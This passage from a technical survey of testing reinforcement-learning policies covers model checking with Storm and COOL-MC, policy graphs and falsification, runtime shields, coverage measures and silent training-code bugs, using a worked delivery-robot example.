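This formula means "with probability at least p, the system stays out of unsafe states until it reaches the goal". The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A run satisfies the part in brackets only if it reaches the goal. A robot that shuttles forever between the start and the bridge therefore violates the formula, although it never falls. It would satisfy the weaker requirement that the probability of ever falling is at most 1 − p. The "until" formula thus covers both a safety property and a liveness property.

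Once the policy's action in each state is fixed, no choices remain in the graph. The result is a Markov chain, in which every state has one set of probabilities for the next state. For the delivery robot, we can calculate the probability of satisfying the formula by working backward:

- The value is 1 at the goal and 0 after a fall.
- The landing always leads to the goal, so its value is 1. The skid always leads to the fall, so its value is 0.
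- The value of the bridge is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
- The start always leads to the bridge, so its value is also 0.99.

The policy therefore meets the requirement for p = 0.99 but not for p = 0.999. In a graph with loops, the equations depend on one another, so the model checker solves them together.

A model checker can also leave the choice of actions open and calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. This gives the lowest possible failure probability from each state, which testers need to judge whether a different policy could have made a failure less likely. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this to a model of intensive-care treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. The best possible policy had a survival probability of 0.875 and the worst 0.633. The trained policy matched the best one,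 so no other policy could have reduced the probability of death in the model.

### How large a system can be

The full graph of an environment often doesn't fit in memory. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built around the model checker Storm, constructs only the part that the policy can reach:

1. It starts in the initial state and asks the network for an action.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities.
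3. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the resulting chain to Storm.

In a collision-avoidance task on an 11 × 11 grid, the agent and two obstacles can each be on any of 121 squares, which gives 121³, or about 1.77 million, combinations. In a second paper, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used the tool on a policy that decides when to repair three road bridges. The table compares these graphs with the one for sepsis treatment.

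| Task | States in full graph | Transitions in full graph | States in policy's chain | Transitions in policy's chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance | 1,885,813 | 212 million | 1,771,561 | 52 million |
| Bridge repair | 156,579 | 51 million | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |

Fixing the policy cut the number of transitions by a factor of about 220 for the bridges but only four in collision avoidance. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, a 12 × 12 grid was too large. Building the chain for the 11 × 11 grid took 65 minutes, because the tool has to query the network in every state, and checking it took five. Model checking gets harder mainly as the number of states grows, while network verifiers struggle with large networks. For example, the bridge policy had four hidden layers of 512 units each, and one check took 51 seconds.

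The graphs in recent work are no larger than earlier ones. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks directly and checked the resulting policies with Storm. The largest graph, for a taxi that has to complete three jobs without running out of fuel, had 16,496 states.

That study shows why agreement with the best actions is a poor measure of safety. One requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never have fewer than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. A language model edited one network until the network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of the states, but it then met the requirement with probability 0 because its few wrong decisions were on the taxi's route. Once the prompt included Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in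 one round.

Model checking covers only the properties and starting states the engineer specifies. All six networks written for two taxi jobs completed them with probability 1, but two of the six completed a third job with probability 0. Likewise, the delivery robot's chain from its usual start doesn't include the side path, so the result of 0.99 doesn't show that the robot always falls when it starts there. To find that failure, the engineer has to add the side path as another starting state.

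COOL-MC also requires a model with discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. Even then, the result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* with a children's board game in which the best strategy wins 63 percent of the time. When they let the probability of each die face vary from 5/36 to 7/36, instead of fixing it at 1/6, the chance of winning could be anywhere from 43 to 80 percent.

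If the delivery robot's engineer knows only that the slip probability is between 0.005 and 0.02, the chance of a safe delivery is between 0.98 and 0.995, so the engineer can't tell whether the policy meets a requirement of 0.99. The sepsis probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and the bridge probabilities are mostly invented. Gross warns against reading the bridge policy's failure probability of 3.55 percent as a real-world figure.

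### Building the graph from recorded runs

Most simulators don't come with a list of states and transition probabilities. One alternative is to build a policy graph by recording the policy's runs, grouping similar states, and counting how often the policy moved from one group to another. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced such graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* to explain a policy's decisions in the context of what it is likely to do next. Unlike a graph of the environment, a policy graph contains only the steps that follow from the policy's own actions.

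A policy graph can be easy to read and still misrepresent the policy. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this in Cart Pole. They described each state with ten conditions, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and built a graph from 2,000 runs per policy. Then they let the graph control the cart by taking the action the policy had chosen most often under each combination of conditions.

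At first the graph often let the pole fall or the cart leave the track, because the ten conditions couldn't describe a pole that leans but stays steady as the cart moves with it. After the researchers added two conditions for this case, the graph succeeded in 78.2 percent of runs, compared with 78.7 percent for the original policies. But when the graph failed, it failed earlier than the original policies, often between steps 25 and 50.

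*StructRL* (2026) identifies two ways in which a graph built from recordings can be wrong. It may merge states that lead to different places, or it may lack a possible transition that nobody has observed yet.

### Checking the graph, then searching for what it missed

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine a policy graph, a model checker and a guided search:

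1. They group the recorded states using CAPS, a method for summarizing policies. CAPS labels each group with phrases such as "near the start" and estimates the probabilities of moving between groups.
2. They train a network, the risk critic, to estimate the future safety cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

   Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)],

   where c is the cost of a step and γ is a discount factor. They label a group "unsafe" if its estimated risk is above a threshold.
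3. Storm checks the formula P≥p [ ¬unsafe U goal ]. If it fails, Storm returns a sequence of groups that leads to an unsafe one, and the procedure ends.
4. If Storm finds no violation, a search runs the policy from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk.
5. At each step, five networks encode the present state and action. If their outputs are similar, the situation probably resembles the recordings, so the search changes the state to make it less familiar. It moves the state in the direction in which the policy's own value estimates become less consistent.
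6. If the risk critic's estimate is above a threshold, the search records a violation and moves on to the next starting state.

The researchers tested well-trained policies on three tasks. In Maze and Navigation2, an agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. In the third, a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours. They compared their search with DRLFuzz, a fuzzer guided by estimated risk, and with a search that looks only for unfamiliar states. Each method had 100 runs.

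Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. The procedure should have stopped there, but the researchers ran the search anyway to see what it would add. They measured diversity as the average distance between the violating trajectories.

| Task | Violations found by Le and colleagues' search | Diversity, Le and colleagues' search | Diversity, DRLFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 94 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
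| Navigation2 | 86 | 5.23 | 11.36 |
| Insulin dosing | fewer than 100 | 71.54 | 34.96 |

Le and colleagues' search found more violations than either baseline in Maze and Navigation2, but DRLFuzz's violations there were about twice as diverse. In insulin dosing, DRLFuzz found the most violations (100), but the search's violations were more diverse and much farther from the recorded data, with a distance of more than 49 compared with 5.8 for DRLFuzz. The search may have found new kinds of failure, but because it alters states, it may also have produced patients who could not exist.

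The counts are less impressive than they look. The search stops each run at its first violation, so 94 violations in 100 runs is close to the maximum. It also starts where the critic estimates the highest risk, and it counts a high estimate as a violation whether or not an accident follows. If the delivery robot's recordings include a slip, the skid will be one of the riskiest recorded states. The search could start there and report a violation immediately, although no policy can avoid the fall from that state. A stricter count would include only flagged states from which the policy fails in the simulator and another policy succeeds.

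The published algorithm also alters a state and queries the policy for an action in it, but contains no instruction to move the simulator to the altered state. The simulator may therefore carry out the action in a different state from the one the policy was given.

The grouping method also affects what Storm finds. With k-means, a standard clustering method, in place of CAPS, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. CAPS preserved the policy's actions better than k-means did, but how well it did so varied by task. The action in its graph matched the policy's in 83 percent of the groups in Navigation2, 51 percent in Maze and only 37 percent in insulin dosing. A proof about the insulin graph would therefore reveal little about the insulin policy.

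### Does the guarantee hold?

Le and colleagues prove a theorem that if the policy has a safety violation, their method misses it with probability at most δ, where δ is a small number. This kind of statement is called a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group with a high risk estimate.
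- The risk critic's error is below a fixed limit for every state and action.
- The method recognizes situations that are missing from the recordings as unfamiliar, except with probability δ.

The first assumption requires the graph to over-approximate what can happen, containing every possible path and perhaps some impossible ones. A graph built from a finite number of recordings can't guarantee this. Suppose we record 200 runs of the delivery robot from its usual start. The probability that the robot slips in none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If none did, the graph would lead from the start to the bridge, the landing and the goal, each step with probability 1, and Storm would report that the policy is perfectly safe. The graph would be missing the unsafe run, which begins at the usual start, where no recorded run had any safety cost.

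The search might not correct this mistake. A hundred more runs over the bridge would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one slip. However, the algorithm checks only the risk estimate, so if the critic was never trained on a skid and rates it as harmless, the robot's fall won't count as a violation.

The graph can be inaccurate even when the recordings include a slip. If the robot slips in one of the 200 runs, its probability of reaching the goal safely in the graph is 99.5 percent. With a required probability of 0.995, the policy should fail the check, but it would pass whenever the recordings contain at most one slip, which happens about 40 percent of the time. The statistical bound for random testing takes the number of runs into account. After 200 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

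The proof also has a gap. According to the proof, an unsafe run outside the graph passes through unfamiliar states, so the search will explore them. But being able to recognize unfamiliar states doesn't help if the search never reaches them. The theorem's bound doesn't depend on the number of starting states or on how long the search runs, so it would be the same for a search limited to a single run. The theorem is best understood as describing an ideal case, and the experiments don't measure whether its assumptions hold.

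Some methods do build a true over-approximation. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) starts with a large set of states that each action might lead to and shrinks it as data arrive. For the robot, such a graph would include the skid until something ruled it out. Successful crossings alone can never rule it out, so the method also needs knowledge about how the environment behaves. Until it has enough, it may be unable to prove that a safe policy is safe.

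Merging states causes the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose the recordings contain 200 clean runs from the start and 50 runs that begin on the side path, where the policy always turns and falls. If the grouping method puts the side path and the landing in one group, 200 of the 250 visits to that group lead to the goal and 50 to the skid. Storm then calculates that the robot falls in 20 percent of runs from its usual start, when the true figure is one percent. Storm's counterexample would go from the start over the bridge to the merged group and into the skid. The policy never takes this path because it always goes forward on the landing.

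Le and colleagues conclude that a policy is certainly unsafe if Storm finds a violation, but this holds only if the violation also occurs in the simulator. Replaying the counterexample there would usually show whether it does. In this example, it would also draw attention to the real fault on the side path.

### What a readable counterexample adds

A fuzzer's counterexample is usually a list of numbers. For Navigation2, Le and colleagues show a counterexample from a policy graph that has three groups of states and two movements. The agent begins "at the start" or in the border zone, moves northeast to a group described as "near the start or left to risk area", and then moves east into the risk area. An engineer can understand the mistake at once and look for similar moves in the recordings.

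The labels can also help the engineer notice a bad merge. The word "or" in the middle group's description shows that it combines two kinds of place. Its estimated risk is nearly the maximum, but perhaps that estimate is right only for the states beside the risk area. Jain and colleagues' backward search would locate the mistake more precisely, but it requires a full model of the environment.

Readable labels are useful even when no counterexample exists. Gross's sepsis policy had the best possible survival probability, so a search for failures would have found none caused by the policy. But in 93.4 percent of the states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue the previous treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that strategy could fail outside the model.

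For the bridges, Gross changed the policy's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years of the 20-year plan. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55 to 7.5 percent. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance toward the end of the plan, when later failures no longer affect its reward.

*AEGIS-RL* extends Le and colleagues' method by adding explanations of individual decisions to the graph's summary of the whole policy. It keeps the model checker and the guided search, and its tests also cover two movement tasks and insulin dosing. It reports finding significantly more, and more varied, violations than searches based on uncertainty or fuzzing. The explanations may make the graph easier to understand, but the graph is still built from recorded runs, so it lacks any transition that doesn't appear in them.

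Neither method's reported results include a test with people. Le and colleagues measured the number, novelty and diversity of violations and the time needed to find them, but not whether reading the counterexamples helped engineers repair policies faster or better.

### Blocking unsafe actions at runtime

The same calculations can protect a policy while it runs. A shield is a program that checks actions before the system carries them out and replaces any that are too dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes the shield from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, and designs it to interfere as rarely as possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a threshold. If every action is too risky, the shield allows the least dangerous ones.

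Suppose the risk of an action is the probability that the robot falls if it makes the safest choices afterwards. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would fix the policy's worse fault by blocking the turn on the side path and making the robot go forward. It would still allow the bridge crossing, which has a risk of 0.01.

With a threshold of 0.005, the shield would also block the crossing, and the robot would have to turn back to the start. Going forward from the start has a risk of zero, because the robot can always turn back, so the shield would allow it and the policy would choose it again. The robot would move back and forth between the start and the bridge forever, which is safe but fails the "until" formula.

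Le and colleagues' shield uses the risk critic instead of a model and switches to a second, more cautious policy when the estimated risk is too high. It reduced the violations found by their search from 94 to 63 in Maze and from 86 to 57 in Navigation2. Storm found no violations in the shielded policies' graphs, so a tester who relied on the graph alone would have approved both policies. The shield and the search also depend on the same critic, so if it underestimates a danger, the shield won't intervene and the search won't report a violation.

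*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses decision trees to make a shield's decisions easier to follow. One tree classifies each state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and smaller trees explain which actions the shield allows there and why it blocks the others.

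## Measuring coverage

Coverage scores are meant to help testers decide when to stop and see what their tests have missed, which they can't learn from a list of failures. Each score is the number of things the tests have exercised divided by the number they could have exercised. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage for neural networks, only two of which propose measures designed for RL policies.

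Ending testing when new tests no longer raise the score is risky, because a flat score may mean only that this way of generating tests has stopped finding anything new. For example, a normal run of the delivery robot from its usual start exercises three of the 11 transitions, or 27 percent. There is about a 60 percent chance that the bridge never slips in 50 runs, in which case the score stays at 27 percent throughout.

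### State coverage and the size of a cell

State coverage is the simplest measure:

state coverage = cells visited / all cells.

If the states are continuous, the tester divides the range of each variable into intervals, and every combination of intervals is a cell. The coverage score is the share of cells that the test runs visit, so it depends on how large the cells are. Suppose a robot's state is its position in a yard measuring 10 by 10 meters, and all its test runs follow the same straight lane from one side to the other, within a single row of cells. If the cells are 5 meters wide, the runs visit 2 of the 4 cells and the score is 50%. If the cells are 1 meter wide, the same runs visit 10 of the 100 cells and the score is 10%.

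| Cell width | Cells visited | Cells in the yard | State coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 m | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The tests are identical in all three rows, so a target such as "80 percent state coverage" is meaningful only if the tester also states the cell size.

Cell size can change which method looks better. He et al., who built the fuzzer CureFuzz, used three grids to score three fuzzers on the RL driving policy in CARLA.

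| Fuzzer | 5 intervals per variable | 10 intervals | 100 intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CureFuzz | 8.0% | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| MDPFuzz | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.003% |
| Diffusion method | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0024% |

CureFuzz ranks first on all three grids, but MDPFuzz and the diffusion method swap ranks twice. Their confidence intervals overlap on the two finer grids, so only the coarse grid shows a clear difference between them. Counts of distinct failures have the same problem. *DreamTest* groups similar failures into clusters and warns that using only one number of clusters can bias a comparison.

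Grids also become unusable as variables are added. Pang and colleagues described a CARLA state with 17 numbers. Dividing each into five intervals would give 763 billion cells, and a score of eight percent would mean visiting 61 billion of them, so the CARLA scores from He and colleagues must be based on only a few variables. In Coop Navi, the game with three cooperating agents, CureFuzz's score on the finest grid was about 10⁻¹⁸.

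### Limits, combinations and actions

One remedy is to score the variables separately or in small groups. Guo and colleagues describe a set of such measures that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, all based on the ranges of states and actions that occurred in training. State boundary coverage asks whether the tests reach the edges of these ranges. With D state variables there are 2D edges, so we can write it as

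state boundary coverage = edges reached / 2D.

This target makes sense in Cart Pole, where the hardest starting states are at the extremes of the range, but not in Mountain Car, where the hardest one is in the middle.

Another measure in the set counts intervals of single variables, or combinations of two or more:

combination coverage = combinations visited / all combinations of that size.

For 17 variables with ten intervals each, there are 170 single intervals, 13,600 pairs and 680,000 triples, compared with 10¹⁷ cells in the full grid. A tester can hope to cover the pairs. Checking larger combinations reveals gaps in testing that smaller ones miss. If the robot drives fast in the yard and slowly on the bridge, its tests cover both "fast" and "bridge" but not driving fast on the bridge, which could be the dangerous case.

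State-action coverage adds the policy's choices:

state-action coverage = state-action pairs exercised / all possible pairs.

The delivery robot has five states in which it can act and two actions, which makes ten state-action pairs. Its policy always takes the same action in a given state, so it can exercise at most five of them, or 50 percent, and runs from the usual start reach four. A deterministic policy with m actions available in every state can cover at most 1/m of the pairs unless the tester forces some actions.

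### What belongs in the denominator

Suppose a building fills 60 of the yard's 100 one-meter cells. Tests that visit every cell outside the building score only 40 percent, so no set of tests can reach an 80 percent target. In a second yard of the same size with no building, tests that visit 50 cells score 50 percent and look more thorough, although they miss half of the cells the robot can reach.

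Counting only the transitions that the policy can reach from the robot's usual start goes too far the other way, because it leaves out the robot's worst fault. Runs from that start can exercise five transitions. That is 100 percent of the five reachable from there, 83 percent of the six that the policy would take from any starting state, and 45 percent of all 11. The sixth transition, which those runs miss, is the faulty turn on the side path.

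*DeepCruiser* (2018), a testing tool for networks with a memory of earlier inputs, uses the training record instead. If M is the set of grouped internal states that the network entered in training and T is the set that the tests reach, then

basic state coverage = |T ∩ M| / |M|.

This leaves out impossible states, because every state in M has occurred at least once. For the robot's positions, M would probably include the side path, since a policy usually tries different routes early in training. M lacks states that never came up in training, so *DeepCruiser* adds a separate score for states up to k steps outside it.

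Some measures have no fixed upper limit, so they are useful for comparing suites but can't show how much remains untested. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* counts unique observations per test case. In Space Invaders, its varied suite had 30.7, compared with 2.3 for a suite of 2,500 top-ranked tests. MDPFuzz's density score has the same limitation, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found no benefit from using it.

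Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls such measures pseudo-coverage, meaning that a higher value is better but no value shows that coverage is complete. Kusari projects the states seen in training onto a two-dimensional map, lays a grid over it and counts the occupied cells. The limits of the map are unknown in advance, so the grid has to grow during training. The method also draws a new map for each batch of episodes and adds its occupied cells to the earlier count. The same state can land in a different place on each map, so the total is hard to interpret.

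### Safe and unsafe transitions

Transition coverage is the share of possible steps between states that the tests have exercised. A single figure can conceal a lot, because most environments have far more safe transitions than unsafe ones. If 990 of 1,000 transitions are safe, tests that never come near danger can score 99 percent. Two scores avoid this:

safe coverage = safe transitions exercised / all safe transitions,

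unsafe coverage = unsafe transitions exercised / all unsafe transitions.

The robot has six safe transitions and five unsafe ones.

| Tests | Safe coverage | Unsafe coverage | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many runs from the usual start | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| The same, plus a run from the side path | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Four forced tests built from the graph | 100% | 80% | 91% |

The run from the side path exposes the robot's worst fault but raises only the unsafe score. The forced tests get the highest score on every measure, although they reveal nothing about the policy.

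A tester should therefore also record whether the tester or the policy chose each action. A forced step from the landing to the skid shows that the simulator models that danger, but the turn on the side path is a failure if the policy chose it. High unsafe coverage suggests that the tests are good, but it also counts against the policy where the policy chose the actions.

### Neuron coverage

All these measures are based on the environment, whereas neuron coverage is the share of neurons in the policy's network that the tests activate. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it for image classifiers and other networks, because counting executed lines of code is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Ten randomly picked inputs executed 100 percent of the code of every network tested, but never activated more than 34 percent of the neurons.

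Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, adapted the measure to policies, which run the network once per step:

neuron coverage at a step = neurons active at that step / all neurons,

cumulative neuron coverage = neurons active at least once so far / all neurons.

If five of a network's eight neurons are active at the first step and four at the second, coverage for the two steps is 63 and 50 percent. If two of those four were inactive at the first step, cumulative coverage is seven out of eight, or 88 percent. Cumulative coverage never falls, so a long test run tends to look thorough.

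A neuron counts as active when its output passes a threshold, no matter by how much. Guo and colleagues describe finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another, for networks that control machines, counts the neurons that stay active for a given length of time.

The analogy with code is weak even with these refinements. A test can't reveal a bug in a line that it never executes, so unexecuted lines are a definite gap. But a network's decision depends on the combined strength of many neurons. Every neuron in the delivery robot's network could activate while the robot crosses the bridge, and the robot could still make a turn on the side path.

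### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Trujillo and colleagues tested two networks with different designs on Mountain Car. They trained each one five times for 1,000 episodes and ran 20 test episodes after every training episode that reached the hilltop. The network with the higher cumulative coverage in training, 95 percent against 86, reached the hilltop in 42 percent of test episodes, and the other network in 77 percent. The correlation between neuron coverage and reward was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second.

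The researchers suggest that exploration explains this, since a policy that tries many useless actions activates many neurons and earns little reward. The result is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a sign of a good policy, though it comes from two networks on one small task. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to find failures, because if high coverage goes with low reward, a search for high coverage might lead to runs in which the policy does badly. The study didn't try such a search.

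The Super Mario study by Tappler and Lorber is more relevant to testers because it measured failures and neuron activation on the same tests. The tests that found more failures did not necessarily activate more neurons, though this result comes from only one policy in one game.

The evidence for state coverage is more favorable but harder to interpret. In He and colleagues' experiments, CureFuzz found the most crashes in four of five systems and also had the highest coverage in those four, though it tied for coverage in one. In the fifth system, Coop Navi, the diffusion method found more crashes than CureFuzz but covered only about a third as much of the coarsest grid. Many of its crashes were near the edge of the permitted area. Once a method has found a weak region, it finds more failures by staying there than by exploring.

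Wang and Xie, who tested teams of agents for unfair rewards, count only the cells that failing episodes passed through:

failure coverage = cells visited by at least one failing episode / all cells.

Ranking the five methods by this score or by number of failures gives the same order in three of the six combinations of game and training algorithm. This is partly because each additional failing episode can only add cells. The score also includes all the cells an episode crossed before anything went wrong.

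Failure counts and coverage can rank tools differently. In a game where agents collect food, MASTest found 4,322 failures in 6 percent of the cells, while STARLA found 2,304 in 78 percent. In a navigation game, Wang and Xie's own tool, FairTest, found 1,055 failures in 44 percent of the cells, while the diffusion method found 736 in 53 percent. Wang and Xie conclude that wider coverage doesn't indicate higher effectiveness. But for an engineer who wants to know how many different things are wrong, 2,304 scattered failures could be more useful than 4,322 similar ones.

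None of these comparisons isolates the effect of coverage. Methods that run more tests tend to visit more cells and find more failures, whether or not one causes the other. A fair test would compare test suites of the same size that differ only in coverage. Until someone does this for RL policies, a low coverage score is useful mainly for finding situations that nobody has tried, and a high score is weak evidence that few failures remain.

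### Checking the decisions that matter most

Ordinary coverage gives every state the same weight, even where the policy's choice makes no difference. The importance ranking that Pranger and colleagues calculate from a graph of the environment avoids this. If e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve after taking action a in state s, then

rank(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a).

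A state such as the robot's skid, where both actions are equally bad, has rank 0, so the method wastes no test there.

In the lava grid described earlier, 33 checks covered only 17 percent of the 196 states but settled all of them, because the method assumes the worst possible action wherever it hasn't checked the policy. Random testing can't settle states it hasn't visited. On the drone task, 50,000 random queries found 1,120 failed tests for the policy built for the strongest wind disturbances, but left the remaining states unsettled.

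If the pessimistic estimate for a state is at least the required probability δ, the policy is guaranteed to stay safe from that state with probability at least δ. If the optimistic estimate is below δ, the policy is guaranteed to fall short of δ from that state. Both guarantees hold at any point during testing, so verdicts already reached remain valid if testing stops early.

They hold only under these conditions:

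- The tester has a model with a finite number of states and actions and the correct probability of every transition.
- A formula defines what counts as safe.
- The policy always takes the same action in the same state, so that one check settles its choice there. Pranger and colleagues leave policies that choose at random to future work.

The guarantee covers only safety, so a robot that shuttles between the start and the bridge without ever slipping would pass. The guarantee also does not cover dangers that the model leaves out, such as a landing that is slippery when the wheels are wet.

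The method can also stop before it has decided every state. It stops once the two estimates differ by less than a chosen margin in every state, and the lava experiment used a margin of 0.05 with a required probability of 1. With those settings, the method would stop after its first three checks of the delivery robot's policy, when the two estimates are 0.99 and 1 for both the start and the bridge. Both states would remain undecided, although the policy fails the requirement from both. With a smaller margin, the method would run the fourth check and decide both states.

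Testing only a sample of states from each cluster, as in the skiing game, gives up the guarantee, and larger clusters don't necessarily save more work. The method finished sooner with smaller clusters because one failed test marks the whole cluster as unsafe. With large clusters, this mislabeled many safe states, which then needed more tests around them.

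## Testing the environment and training code

The methods described so far test the policy on the assumption that the software that produced it is correct. Testers usually run the policy in the environment where it was trained, so a fault in that environment distorts both the training and the tests.

### Why training bugs are silent

Bugs in training code are harder to notice than bugs in ordinary software, which often cause a crash or a visibly wrong answer. Training code produces a policy, and nobody knows in advance how good that policy should be. Training also adapts to whatever data it gets, so if a bug feeds it slightly wrong rewards or outdated sensor readings, the policy usually still improves and the learning curve looks normal.

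Random variation between training runs makes the damage from bugs even harder to see. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) trained 20 Lunar Lander policies with the same DQN code and different random seeds. The average reward was 155, with a standard deviation of 84. An engineer who trains one policy and gets a reward of 100 can't tell whether the code has a bug or the seed was unlucky.

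*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 48 types of fault that developers run into, based on 2,787 posts from GitHub and question-and-answer sites. The faults include a poor discount factor, rewards that arrive too rarely, and flags that mark the end of an episode at the wrong moment.

Popular libraries have such bugs too. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Stable-Baselines3, a collection of RL algorithms. Two of its algorithms, A2C and PPO, stored end-of-episode flags from the wrong step without crashing. Testing tools can also have bugs, as MDPFuzz's released code did.

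### A time limit mistaken for the end of an episode

Most simulators stop a run after a fixed number of steps, and the training code has to treat this differently from a real ending. Many algorithms learn the value of an action by moving their estimate toward a target. With the discounting used for the delivery robot, the target is

γ(r + V(s′)) if the episode can continue from the next state s′,

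γr if the episode has really ended.

Here r is the reward for the step and V(s′) is the estimated return from s′. (Textbooks often apply the discount one step later, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Suppose the robot goes forward from the side path to the landing, and the time limit stops the run there. The landing is worth 0.9, so the correct target is 0.9 × (0 + 0.9) = 0.81. If the code treats the cut-off as a real ending, it sets the target to 0, the same as for a step into the skid, and so trains the robot as though a good move had caused a fall.

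Now suppose the limit cuts off one step in ten, wherever the robot is. The average target for this step drops to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The error grows with distance from the goal because each earlier target uses the reduced estimate. The value of turning at the start falls from 0.729 to 0.590. But the bridge loses value in the same proportion, so the side path still looks slightly better and the bug doesn't change the robot's behavior.

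It does once the routes differ in length. Suppose the side path takes one more step and the bridge slips 15 percent of the time.

| Route | Steps to the goal | Correct value | Value with the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side path | 4 | 0.656 | 0.478 |
| Bridge | 3 | 0.620 | 0.502 |

With correct code, the robot learns to take the side path and never falls. The bug makes it learn to take the bridge instead, and it falls in 15 percent of its deliveries, although the simulator is correct and the code raises no error. The buggy code penalizes every step except the last, so the robot learns to favor short routes over safe ones.

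A time limit is a true terminal state only if it is part of the task, for example if the parcel is worthless after 20 steps. In that case, the policy also needs to know how much time is left.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, put this bug into Pendulum, a task in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. They trained 15 policies with the bug, and for three of them every time limit counted as a real ending. Both of their learning-curve checks missed the bug even in those three.

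### Faults between the environment and the trainer

Gou and Lu injected up to 23 bugs, including the time-limit bug, into the data that the environment and trainer exchange. Their system, PlugRL, runs the two as separate programs that send each other messages, so the researchers could change any value in transit.

| Data | Injected faults |
| --- | --- |
| Observations, actions and rewards | zeros, the previous step's value, a value from another copy of the environment, or rounding |
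| Actions | also limited to half their range |
| End of an episode | invented, left out, or of the wrong kind |
| Whole steps | skipped, with made-up feedback |

The researchers trained policies with PPO on Pendulum, on a robot arm that pushes an object, and on the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each fault changed either a single value, one percent of the values, or all of them. On Pendulum, they also tried 0.1 and 10 percent.

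They compared several ways of detecting the faults. One was a gain threshold, which requires the reward to rise by a set amount during training and is similar to what an engineer would use if they only looked at whether the policy learned. With up to 10 percent of values wrong, it caught at most one run in ten. With every value wrong, it still caught only 33 to 48 percent of runs, depending on the task.

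A stricter check compared a run's final reward with those of ten fault-free runs and flagged the run if its reward was more than three standard deviations from their mean. It raised one false alarm in 40 fault-free runs, but it caught at most 21 percent of the faulty runs unless every value was wrong. Changing the seed usually shifted the final reward about as much as a single wrong value did, or more.

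The detector that worked is a step ledger. At each step, code wrapped around the environment records what the environment received and returned, and separate code records what the trainer sent and received. On the three tasks where the researchers used the ledger, comparing the two records exposed the fault in all 585 faulty runs and located the first wrong value each time. The comparison raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault.

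The perfect score is not very surprising, because the researchers defined these faults as differences between the two records. The more useful finding is that the method is practical. It added a median of three percent to the training time on Pendulum, and it also worked when the environment and trainer ran on different machines. But the method can't detect mistakes inside the environment. If a programmer types the wrong slip probability for the delivery robot's bridge, both records will contain the same wrong outcomes, so they will still match.

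The faults also did less harm to the policies than one might expect. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both learning-curve checks, 723 produced policies that, in a clean environment, scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. Gou and Lu warn that this may not hold for long tasks, tasks with rare rewards or real robots.

An experiment's records can be wrong even when the policy is fine. When the researchers replaced every reward on Pendulum with zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score there, while the policies actually scored below −1,100. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, the standard interface for RL simulators, had a similar fault. In one mode, its statistics left out the first reward of almost every episode. A researcher comparing a method logged in this mode with one logged correctly would have seen a difference that didn't exist.

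### Comparing implementations of the same algorithm

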